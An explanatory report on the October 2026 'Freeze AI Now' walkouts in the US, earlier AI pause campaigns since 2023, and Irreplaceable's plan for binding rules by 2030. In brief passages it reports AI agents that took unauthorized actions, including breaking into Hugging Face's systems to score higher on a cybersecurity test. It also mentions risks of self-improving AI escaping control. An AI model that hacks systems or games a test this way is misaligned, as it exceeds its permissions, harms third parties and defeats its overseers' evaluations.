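# The October 20, 2026 "Freeze AI Now" protests in the United States

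## What happened on October 20, 2026, and what a freeze on AI would stop

On Tuesday, October 20, 2026, students and activists in the United States left their classes and held rallies under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable, an advocacy group that began work in August, called for the protests. Its web page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists partners including National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. Activists rallied across 50 cities and campuses, as KQED reported in *Freeze AI Now* (2026), and one group gathered outside the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They wanted AI development to stop until the public and Congress had set rules for it. Irreplaceable also wants the public to control how AI is used and share in its economic benefits.

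The documented crowds were small. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI. In New York State, News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students from SUNY Purchase and Fordham University. The figure of 50 places shows roughly how far the call spread but does not measure turnout. How much the protesters were asking for depends on which part of AI development would stop, and understanding that takes some knowledge of how a company makes a model.

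### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written by more than 100 independent experts and published in February, divides the making of such models into stages, which overlap in practice.

Developers start by collecting data, mostly from across the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. The model is a very large network of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights hold what the model learns. During a training run, computers feed the model examples, compare its output with what it should have produced, and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. The model gets its abilities from these adjustments rather than from instructions that people write by hand.

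The largest such run is pretraining, which takes the model through billions or trillions of examples. It lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The *International AI Safety Report* put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little polish. Developers then tune the model in a stage called post-training. They may train it further on specialized examples, such as medical images. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward signal for good outputs and a penalty for bad ones. Sometimes people judge the outputs, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer instead. Post-training needs less computing power than pretraining but much more human labor, and developers alternate between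 tuning and testing until the model meets their specifications.

The company then builds a product around the model, adding a chat window, filters for harmful requests and access to other software. It can keep the system for its own staff, sell access over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download. It can never recall the weights once it has published them. After release, the company keeps tuning the model without repeating the pretraining.

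Using an AI model takes computing power, as well as training it, and "reasoning" models use more because they work through intermediate steps before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, earlier improvements came mostly from bigger models and more pretraining, but by the start of 2026 they were coming increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. A freeze that stopped only the giant pretraining runs would still allow improvements from these newer methods.

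### Four places where a freeze could bite

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an example six weeks after the protests. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior matches what people intend. Anthropic's current models stayed on sale, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

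A legal freeze on new training runs would work the same way, only for longer. A company could not start training a new model, but it could keep selling its existing one to as many customers as its computers can serve. Such a law would not protect an office worker who fears being replaced by today's AI. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as a training run. If the definition left out post-training, existing models would keep getting better during the freeze. Smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones would improve too. That technique is a cheap way to spread existing abilities, but it cannot by itself produce models more capable than the best existing ones.

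A halt to releasing models would have nearly the opposite effect. The public would get nothing new, while the company kept training models and using its strongest system internally. Outsiders know little about the AI that companies run internally, as the *International AI Safety Report* observes, so this kind of freeze would do least for people who worry about an accident inside the laboratory. It would do more for people who worry about how the next product will affect their work or their schools, at least while it lasted.

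Lawmakers could also restrict the use of AI to do AI research. The fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human direction. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that this could raise the risk of humans losing control. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) quoted the warning and disputed it, citing the project's own research against the idea that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful system. Amodei nevertheless made a speed limit on self-improvement one of the principles for legislation in his November essay (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Such a rule would be hard to enforce from outside because it restricts what a company does with its existing models on its own machines. Another of Amodei's principles, placing evaluators inside the companies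 with the same access as employees, seems to address this difficulty.

The last place a freeze could apply is the building site, through a *data center moratorium*, a temporary halt to building the large computing facilities on which AI runs. Inspectors could easily spot a breach because data center construction is so visible. But a moratorium would act slowly, since existing centers would keep running and a company could carry out its next training run on chips it already owns. Over some years, a shortage of computing power would limit both training and everyday use, though developers have learned to spread training across several sites, which makes any one site matter less. Some protesters also objected to the data centers themselves. One sign that KQED saw outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

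### Pause, freeze and ban

People use these words loosely. KQED called the October 20 demand a freeze in its headline and a pause in its opening sentence. The differences mostly affect when the stop would end and who would have to obey it.

A *pause* is a temporary stop to some AI development, whether a company chooses it or a law requires it. Two leading companies had already paused some of their work by October 20. Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after two incidents in which its systems acted without authorization. Among leading laboratories, only OpenAI had disclosed such a step before, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Both companies were slowing some releases and pausing some training, "but neither is stopping", Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after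 Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It added that the industry had settled on the milder word "pacing".

A *lifting condition* is whatever must be true before a pause or freeze ends. Anthropic had a modest one in the summer, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its old job, and someone inside the company could check whether it had.

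Companies have been less willing to stop for long on their own. In a *conditional pause*, a company promises to stop if the other leading companies stop too. The reasoning is that companies face a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the industry in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two companies might both prefer slowing down together to racing each other, but each gains by racing whatever the other does. If its rival stops, it takes the lead, and if its rival races, it at least keeps up. So both race unless each can bind the other to slow down and check that it complies.

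Anthropic built its June 2026 proposal on this logic. It required all the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described the proposal as conditional and collective, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind and make nobody safer. Such an offer is weak because it commits a laboratory to nothing until the others accept. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think it "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The delay in November is some evidence against that reading, since Anthropic made it without waiting for anyone. Six weeks is short, but Amodei called it "very substantial"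 for a race in which the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as StanislavKrym (2026) quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

A *ban* is a legal prohibition with no fixed end date. In September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced a bill that would both ban superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI.

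The *freeze* of October 20 is a demand to stop further AI development until rules are in place. It is meant to be temporary, like a pause, but has no end date, like a ban. The clearest statement of when it would end is in *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), the sign-up form for an October 13 workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which invited people to help organize the walkout. The form calls for AI development to stop "until a plan is established for safety, public oversight, and shared benefits". This condition is far looser than Anthropic's criteria for its engineers. The plan could be a statute or a white paper, and the form doesn't specify who would judge whether it is good enough. The freeze's scope is just as broad. Both the form and Boston 25 News's account of the organizers' demands, *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze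 on AI development* (2026), refer to "AI development" without singling out training, release, AI research by AI, or construction.

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* calls for binding federal regulations to be in place by January 1, 2030. It does not tie the freeze to that date, but a freeze that began on the day of the walkouts and lasted until then would run for more than three years. A federal law would remove the prisoner's dilemma among US companies by binding all of them, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says US companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months, so a three-year freeze in the US alone would erase that lead long before the freeze ended. Whether this objection is decisive depends on how one weighs a lost lead against the danger of the models themselves, and on whether China could be brought into an agreement in the meantime.

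### Why fears about jobs and extinction met in one slogan

By the autumn of 2026 there was some evidence for both fears. At the end of 2025, AI agents, which are models that plan and use software tools to reach a goal, could already complete a variety of programming tasks with little oversight. In July 2026, agents acting autonomously broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Anthropic's incidents involved models whose usual cyber safeguards it had removed for testing, so they are better evidence of what the models could do than of how the products on sale behaved. Still, an agent that can break into a company's computers can probably do a fair amount of a junior programmer's work. Ryan Dolinsky, a senior studying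 mathematics and computer science at SUNY Purchase, told News 12 of a fear that AI would replace the entry-level coding jobs open to new graduates.

Irreplaceable wrote its walkout call both for people who fear human extinction and for people worried about harms such as job losses. The walkout page quotes AI researchers who think the technology could kill everyone, and accuses AI companies of destroying jobs and wrecking the climate. The group wants "a say" (public control over AI's use), "a stake" (a share in its benefits) and "a slowdown" (no AI that threatens human existence). Humans in Control, one of the walkout partners, shares these concerns. Its principles, set out in *Announcing Humans in Control* (2026), include that AI should help people rather than replace them and that nobody should build AI that humans cannot control.

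The alliance makes sense because both groups fear the next, more capable model. A freeze would hold that model back, so the marchers need not agree on why they want one. They would have to agree on more when discussing whether to lift it. A law that shared out the profits of AI might satisfy someone who marched over jobs, but not someone who wants proof that humans can keep control. Campaigners are familiar with this mix of motives. An organizer with PauseAI, a group whose core message is the risk of extinction, guessed in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other harms from AI.

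## Calls to pause AI from the 2023 open letter to spring 2026

The best known of the earlier calls is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. None of the leading companies did. Over the next three years, campaigners reworded their demands, held street protests, and increasingly appealed to governments instead of the companies.

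### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the letter in March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the companies couldn't arrange this quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium.

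The letter also called for laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts would audit the results. Meanwhile, governments would set up AI regulators, track large stocks of computing power and make developers liable for harm. AI development not covered by the pause could continue. Within days, the Future of Life Institute added in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that companies could keep selling products already on the market.

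Institute staff wrote the text after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signers first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported the first count on March 29, and the total eventually reached 31,810. The early list was unreliable because people shared the letter on social media before its planned release and someone maliciously added the names of people who had never signed.

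### What the critics said in 2023

Some of the letter's sharpest critics also wanted AI companies under tighter control. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accused the signers of "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the power of its target. The letter relied on a paper by OpenAI for its claim that AI was becoming competitive with humans, but Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a model's score on a bar exam is a poor measure of how useful it is in practice. They also thought the exaggeration helped the companies, which could cite the danger as a reason to keep their models secret.

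Second, they complained that the letter neglected existing harms. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. Workers who filtered toxic material out of ChatGPT's outputs earned less than $2 an hour. A pause on new models would not help these workers or the artists whose pictures companies had used without paying them.

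The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, and the paper's four listed authors objected to the letter as well. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned out those proposals, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices, according to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

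A pause would also have been hard to enforce. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the signers were treating AI like nuclear weapons or human cloning, although language models are far cheaper and many people already know how to build them. A model in the same class as GPT-3, OpenAI's system of 2020, could by then run on an ordinary laptop, which made such software impossible to contain.

The institute answered some objections better than others. It proposed measuring a model's power by the total computation used to train it, which is workable because a company must plan that computation in advance, but it gave no number for the threshold. It listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to labor among its concerns, and argued that people could work on these present harms and on larger risks at the same time. That is true, but the pause would still have done nothing for the people already harmed.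 The institute also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, which is reasonable but would be a poor defense of a freeze lasting years.

The charge of hype has become hard to defend since July 2026, when some models broke into another company's systems on their own. The argument about enforcement has partly held up. Small models did spread beyond anyone's control, but the letter was aimed at the largest training runs, which still need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of money. Narayanan and Kapoor also saw early that bigger models were no longer the main source of improvement, and they expected progress to come from connecting models to other software. A rule that covers only the largest training runs now misses more than it would have in 2023.

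### Why the companies kept training

Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that a "race to the bottom" had kept the companies from stopping. The institute had seen this prisoner's dilemma from the start and hoped that a public promise by all the companies would resolve it. But the letter named nobody to collect the promises or check that companies kept them, and companies faced no penalty for ignoring it. The fallback was a government moratorium, but officials had no law ready for imposing one.

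Tegmark also said, after the letter had failed, that he had not expected it to stop the companies. The Future of Life Institute's writing from March supports his account, since it said the proposal could help "channel the political will" for slower measures. On that view, the letter was mainly a way to get attention, and it got a lot. The institute later acknowledged in its newsletter that "a pause never materialized" and that the race had, if anything, intensified, but it credited the letter with starting a public conversation about extinction.

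By the end of the six months, the campaign's leaders were focusing on government regulation, as the title of the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) shows. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, placed his hopes in an international AI summit that the British government had scheduled for November. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), he now spoke of "slowing down" AI, a milder goal than stopping it for six months. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised only that the summit would be "a step forward".

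### One sentence about extinction

Two months after the letter, on May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not call for a pause or halt in AI development (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

This made it easy to sign. The chief executives of three leading laboratories signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. Meta's leaders did not. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 other signers, far fewer than the pause letter had, but the list included people who could have halted a training run themselves. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*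 says it was meant to make the subject easier to discuss and to show how many experts took it seriously.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and Narayanan disagreed with that emphasis in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had tried to cover both concerns in the press release by listing misinformation and malicious use as risks that already needed attention.

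The companies went on building more powerful models, so the statement did no more than the letter to slow development. But activists have used it ever since to argue that the people building this technology have said in writing that it might kill everyone.

### PauseAI takes to the streets

PauseAI, a volunteer group formed in 2023, wanted to turn such warnings into public pressure. Joseph Miller, who now directs the British branch, said that only he and the organizer, Alistair Stewart, came to its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*).

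PauseAI's first big international effort was on October 21, 2023, eleven days before the British summit. Organizers planned protests in seven places in six countries, including San Francisco, Boston, London and Melbourne. In a press release, PauseAI (2023) counted eight countries and included Jerusalem. These counts are of planned protests, and some may have drawn only a handful of people. *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023), in a local newspaper, announced the London protest in Parliament Square as the "biggest protest yet". It must have drawn fewer than 50 people, because *One year of PauseAI UK*, the branch's 2026 review, notes that none of its protests before about spring 2025 had reached that size.

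PauseAI's demands were much tougher than the letter's. It wanted a global moratorium and told policymakers not to let companies build superintelligence at all. Rules and restrictions on hardware would have to apply before training started, because it is very hard to stop a new ability from spreading once it exists. PauseAI asked less of companies, saying that if they believed their own warnings, they should say publicly that they would support a pause "in principle". PauseAI (2023) repeated these demands on November 1 at Bletchley Park, where the summit was meeting.

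Street protests grew slowly after that. According to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, about 20 people gathered outside a government department in London in May 2024. A protest at Google DeepMind in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen.

PauseAI UK may have had more effect by lobbying. In August 2025 it published a letter, eventually signed by 63 British politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Google had not given the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to the next major version. PauseAI UK points to the timing, but that is the only evidence of a connection, and Google could have had other reasons.

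### A ban with two lifting conditions

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 open letter with a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

The signers were more politically diverse than in 2023. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak signed, some for the second time, as did Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that day that Prince Harry and Meghan had signed too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total above 50,000 signatures, and the institute's website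 later showed 134,015. Adding a name online takes a minute, so these totals measure reach more than commitment. One published count of 71,390 included 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The later call to prohibit superintelligence addressed two criticisms of the 2023 letter. A prohibition would bind rival companies by law instead of relying on their promises, and superintelligence is a more meaningful threshold than "more powerful than GPT-4", which any good new model would soon pass. But the new threshold is harder to apply. An inspector can calculate how much computation a planned training run will use, but nobody can be certain whether a model will outperform humans until it exists, and by then it may be too late.

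Signers described the text differently. Russell said in the launch release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). (The institute's website now dates the release to March 2026.) Another signer, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The second description fits the text better, since the prohibition has no end date and the conditions for lifting it are demanding.

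Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, read the statement as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. He expected any reasonable version of the prohibition to leave AI development largely unaffected for a few years. That may have been right in 2025, but it depends on superintelligence being some way off. If AI systems begin improving themselves, as Anthropic warned eight months later that they might, the same prohibition could apply to a company's next model.

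### The London march of February 28, 2026

The largest street protest specifically about AI up to that point took place in London the following winter. PauseAI UK organized it with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against the present harms of AI. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a cofounder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had started Pull the Plug a few months earlier. They wanted citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI should develop. The marchers set off from OpenAI's London office and passed those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google.

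Their central demand was the one PauseAI had put to companies in 2023. PauseAI UK's sign-up page, *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, asked the chief executive of every AI company to publicly support a pause "in principle". Each would agree to stop if every other company did so at the same time and independent auditors checked that companies and countries were honoring an international treaty. Hassabis had already said he would support such a pause, as PauseAI (2026) noted in its press release, so the marchers were mainly addressing OpenAI and Anthropic.

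This was a step back from demanding a ban, and PauseAI UK presented it as a win that could come soon. In a sense, it came in June, when Anthropic made its conditional proposal, though there is no evidence that the march influenced the proposal.

Many marchers had concerns other than extinction. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’ A nascent AI protest coalition* described picture-book illustrators who feared that AI would take their work and people worried about data centers' water use. Others, including PauseAI's leaders, spoke about extinction. Lurken told the reporter that the two camps, which had often disagreed, did not have to choose between their concerns. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer for the group gave a similar account and recalled a passing lawyer who used AI every day to draft documents and was nervous about his job.

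Lloyd Evans, a columnist who joined the march, was unimpressed. In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, Evans (2026) recalled experts in the 1970s predicting that the silicon chip would leave almost everyone in Britain idle by 1999. That is a fair reason to be wary of forecasts about jobs, but it has little bearing on whether people could control a system more capable than they are.

The estimates of the crowd range from 100 to "thousands", partly because people counted different things.

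| Source | Figure | What it covers and where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Evans | 100 | The opening rally, before the march set off; a columnist's impression |
| PauseAI | More than 300 | People marching; an organizer's figure, issued the same day without a method |
| Transformer | 300 | The peak of the event; an estimate in a reporter's account |
| Pull the Plug, quoted by Transformer | 500 | The whole day, including the assembly after the march; an organizer's figure |
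| Extinction Rebellion UK | "Thousands" | People marching; a volunteer's impression |

The most believable attendance figure is about 300. PauseAI had reason to exaggerate but still gave a figure close to Transformer's. However, Transformer's reporter may have heard the number from the organizers, in which case the two figures are one estimate. Evans's figure of 100 is consistent with 300 if people arrived late. No one else who was there supports the figure of "thousands".

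A crowd of 300 is tiny for a London protest, but MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal covered the march. PauseAI UK estimates that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months, and it imagines a march of a million people forcing the prime minister to open treaty negotiations. At that rate, a crowd of 300 would take almost seven years to reach a million. The group is counting on a serious AI accident to speed up growth. PauseAI UK also says that half of the London marchers came through Pull the Plug, so some of the growth came from working with another group.

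An organizer of a 2026 US march found, in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, that almost everyone there had a personal connection to someone else who was going. Leaflets and posters brought in few strangers. Recruiting one person at a time is slow, but growth continued after the spring. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put attendance at a PauseAI rally on November 21 at around 1,000.

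### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

On March 4, 2026, four days after the London march, a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a far longer list of demands. Coalition members had drafted it in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans at the end of January. Only one of its 33 principles would directly prohibit superintelligence.

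That principle repeats the two conditions of 2025 with a small change. Scientists would now have to agree that superintelligence "can" be done safely, whereas the earlier statement required them to agree that it "will" be. The new wording is weaker because researchers could satisfy it by showing that a safe method exists, even if a hurried company used a different one. Another principle partly makes up for this by ruling out systems designed to improve themselves autonomously or to resist being shut down.

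Much of the rest of the declaration deals with the present harms that critics had accused the 2023 signers of neglecting. Companies would have to test chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts before releasing them, and label AI content that people could mistake for human work. Developers would be legally liable for defects, and executives could face criminal penalties if they were responsible for prohibited products aimed at children or for catastrophic harm. The declaration also says that the benefits of AI should be shared broadly and that decisions about its role in work and society need democratic support. Irreplaceable later based its "stake" and "say" on the same two ideas.

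This breadth brought in groups that had little to do with the earlier letters. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) listed the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the supporters. PauseAI and Vael Gates of Humans in Control were also supporters. By then, the Future of Life Institute was also running an advertising campaign of up to $8 million aimed at ordinary voters in five states.

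Project Liberty Institute, one of the supporters, said when it signed the declaration that some of the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy. The declaration set no deadline and did not call for an immediate halt to AI development. It would have allowed companies to train a somewhat better model the next day, provided the model fell short of superintelligence and respected the other principles.

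## Irreplaceable and its partners, August to October 2026

Irreplaceable launched in August 2026, five months after the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and raised much the same concerns. Unlike the declaration, it set a deadline, January 1, 2030, and planned to meet it by building a mass movement. By the week of the walkout it had 22 partner organizations, most of which had formed to campaign on issues other than AI.

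### Founders and money

KQED described Irreplaceable as a nonprofit founded by climate activists, "leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions". The wording leaves unclear whether unions themselves helped start the group or only some of their leaders did. Those leaders may have joined in a personal capacity, without bringing the staff, money and access to members that a union can provide.

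Irreplaceable's executive director, Phil Aroneanu, co-founded the climate group 350.org and has also worked for the American Civil Liberties Union and Climate United, according to Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026). Jon Warnow, another 350.org co-founder, became executive director of Humans in Control, one of the walkout partners, on August 10. In October, Bill McKibben, the best known of 350.org's founders, argued in *We Need a Human Environmentalism to Fight AI's Assault on Meaning* (2026) that AI threatens to make people irrelevant by intruding on the activities that give their lives meaning, and called for a movement to fight this.

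Irreplaceable organized October 20 much like the days of action that 350.org became known for, in which volunteers in many places hold their own events under one slogan. On October 14, Irreplaceable told supporters that it was still confirming sites. Two days later, it listed 22 sites on its walkout page, each marked "Details coming soon", and invited anyone to host another.

Irreplaceable collects donations through ActBlue, a payment service for Democratic candidates and progressive causes. Its home page and published plan do not identify any funders, give the group's legal form, or show whether it depends on small gifts or a few large ones.

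The legal form affects what the group may do in an election year. A 501(c)(3) charity, named after a section of the US tax code, cannot support candidates, while a 501(c)(4) can do some election work. Humans in Control has one of each, and uses its 501(c)(4) for work with candidates that its 501(c)(3) cannot legally fund. Irreplaceable plans to offer support to politicians who endorse its aims, and people who sign up for its text messages agree to receive "voter contact", so it will probably need something like a 501(c)(4) as well. Neither type generally has to publish its donors' names, so Irreplaceable's first tax return, which would normally come in 2027, may show how much money it raised but not from whom.

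Humans in Control has been more open about whose money it will take. It accepts gifts from employees of the leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives.

The AI industry will almost certainly outspend these groups. The news site Blavity compared two super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Guardrails Alliance, which favors AI regulation, had raised about $5 million and hoped to raise at least $15 million more. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had raised more than $100 million. Irreplaceable acknowledges this gap in its plan ("They have the money. We have each other") and relies on numbers of people instead.

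### The plan for 2026 to 2030

Irreplaceable has published a plan with one task for each year.

Irreplaceable planned to build a base of supporters in 2026, which left it about five months after its August launch. The group believes that people are already angry about data centers, electric bills, layoffs and what AI is doing to children, and it wants to turn that anger into political power by "bringing millions of people into the fight".

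In 2027 it would convene a coalition of workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders, along with labor, consumer, child safety and climate organizations, to write a shared federal agenda on AI.

In 2028, a presidential election year, the movement would press every politician to endorse its three aims in return for its support. In 2029 it would push the new president and Congress to pass a law within a hundred days. The law would protect workers and families, defend civil freedoms and draw "a hard line against catastrophic risk". Members of Congress who sided with the AI companies would face hundreds of angry people at their town hall meetings. Binding regulations would be in place by January 1, 2030.

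The schedule for the last step is very tight. The new president takes office on January 20, 2029, so the hundred days end on April 30. That leaves eight months to turn a law into working rules. Federal agencies often need longer for a major regulation, so Congress would probably have to write the important limits into the law itself to meet the deadline. The coalition would then need detailed legal text ready before the election, so the work of writing the agenda in 2027 matters more than it may seem.

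The choice of 2029 is easier to defend. Humans in Control, which is working toward the same year, argues that candidates in a contested primary are still forming their positions, so volunteers who ask questions have an unusual chance to influence them. It is recruiting in the states likely to vote first in the 2028 primaries. The next president will also have wide authority over federal agencies and international negotiations, and the group hopes for executive action in early 2029, which would not have to wait for Congress.

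### "Now" and 2030

The slogan "Freeze AI Now" doesn't fit this timetable. The plan never mentions a freeze and has no step for winning one before 2029. It ends with "a legal wall" against AI that endangers people and the planet. That would leave companies free to develop other kinds. Irreplaceable's careers form gives a similarly narrow mission, to prevent superintelligence that poses existential risks. As late as September 23, the group advertised a public conversation with Aroneanu about what serious AI policy would look like "on a 2029 horizon".

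The other speaker that evening was the journalist Garrison Lovely. Two days later, *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) drew lessons for AI from the nuclear freeze, the 1980s campaign for the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop building nuclear weapons. Irreplaceable's walkout page made the same comparison.

Treating the freeze as a stopgap until the permanent rules arrived wouldn't easily reconcile the two. If the companies won't stop by themselves, the current president and Congress would have to impose the freeze, but the plan relies on their successors instead.

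The freeze is more likely a recruiting demand. A group trying to build a base quickly needs a demand short enough to fit on a sign, and "binding regulations by January 1, 2030" is too long. Campaigns also often ask for more than they expect to get. The risk is that people who walked out to stop AI now will have to keep turning up for three years while companies continue to release better models.

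The timetable is also hard to reconcile with the dangers the group advertises. Its walkout page quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. If that risk were spread evenly over the ten years, nearly a third of it would fall before 2030. Someone who believes this figure should find the plan alarmingly slow. Still, if no law can pass before 2029, a more urgent timetable would not make one pass sooner. The published plan probably reflects what Irreplaceable thinks it can achieve better than the slogan does.

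### The partners

The walkout page listed 18 partners on October 14 and 22 on October 16. Sorted by their main cause, they were:

| Kind of group | Partners on October 16 |
|---|---|
| Climate and environment | Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch, Campus Climate Network, Climate Defenders |
| Labor | National Nurses United |
| Consumer | Public Citizen |
| Youth politics | Gen-Z for Change, Voters of Tomorrow, Blue Future |
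| Women's rights | Women's March, UltraViolet |
| Racial justice and immigrant communities | 18 Million Rising, Make the Road States |
| Community organizing | Popular Democracy in Action, New York Communities for Change |
| AI risk | Humans in Control, Evitable, Stop the AI Race |
| Other | Everyday People, Schools Drop ICE, Generation Common Good, Center for Organizing |

The list identifies the partners but not what each of them did. Four groups joined within a week of the walkout, which left them little time to bring anyone. Unlike the coalition planned for 2027, the list includes no teachers' union and, judging by the names, no religious or child safety organization.

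Climate groups form the largest bloc. Their interest in AI began with its energy use. In January 2026, *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?* (Low, 2026) described their early efforts to influence AI policy as a counterweight to companies that lobby for loose rules while disguising AI's energy use and climate impact. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) reported that by June, local campaigns against data centers were reinvigorating the climate movement while climate policy was stalled.

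In an interview with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the writer Naomi Klein recalled that technology companies used to present themselves as greener than other businesses, and that Amazon had invested heavily in renewable energy. She argued that the companies cannot keep their climate promises while racing each other to build AI.

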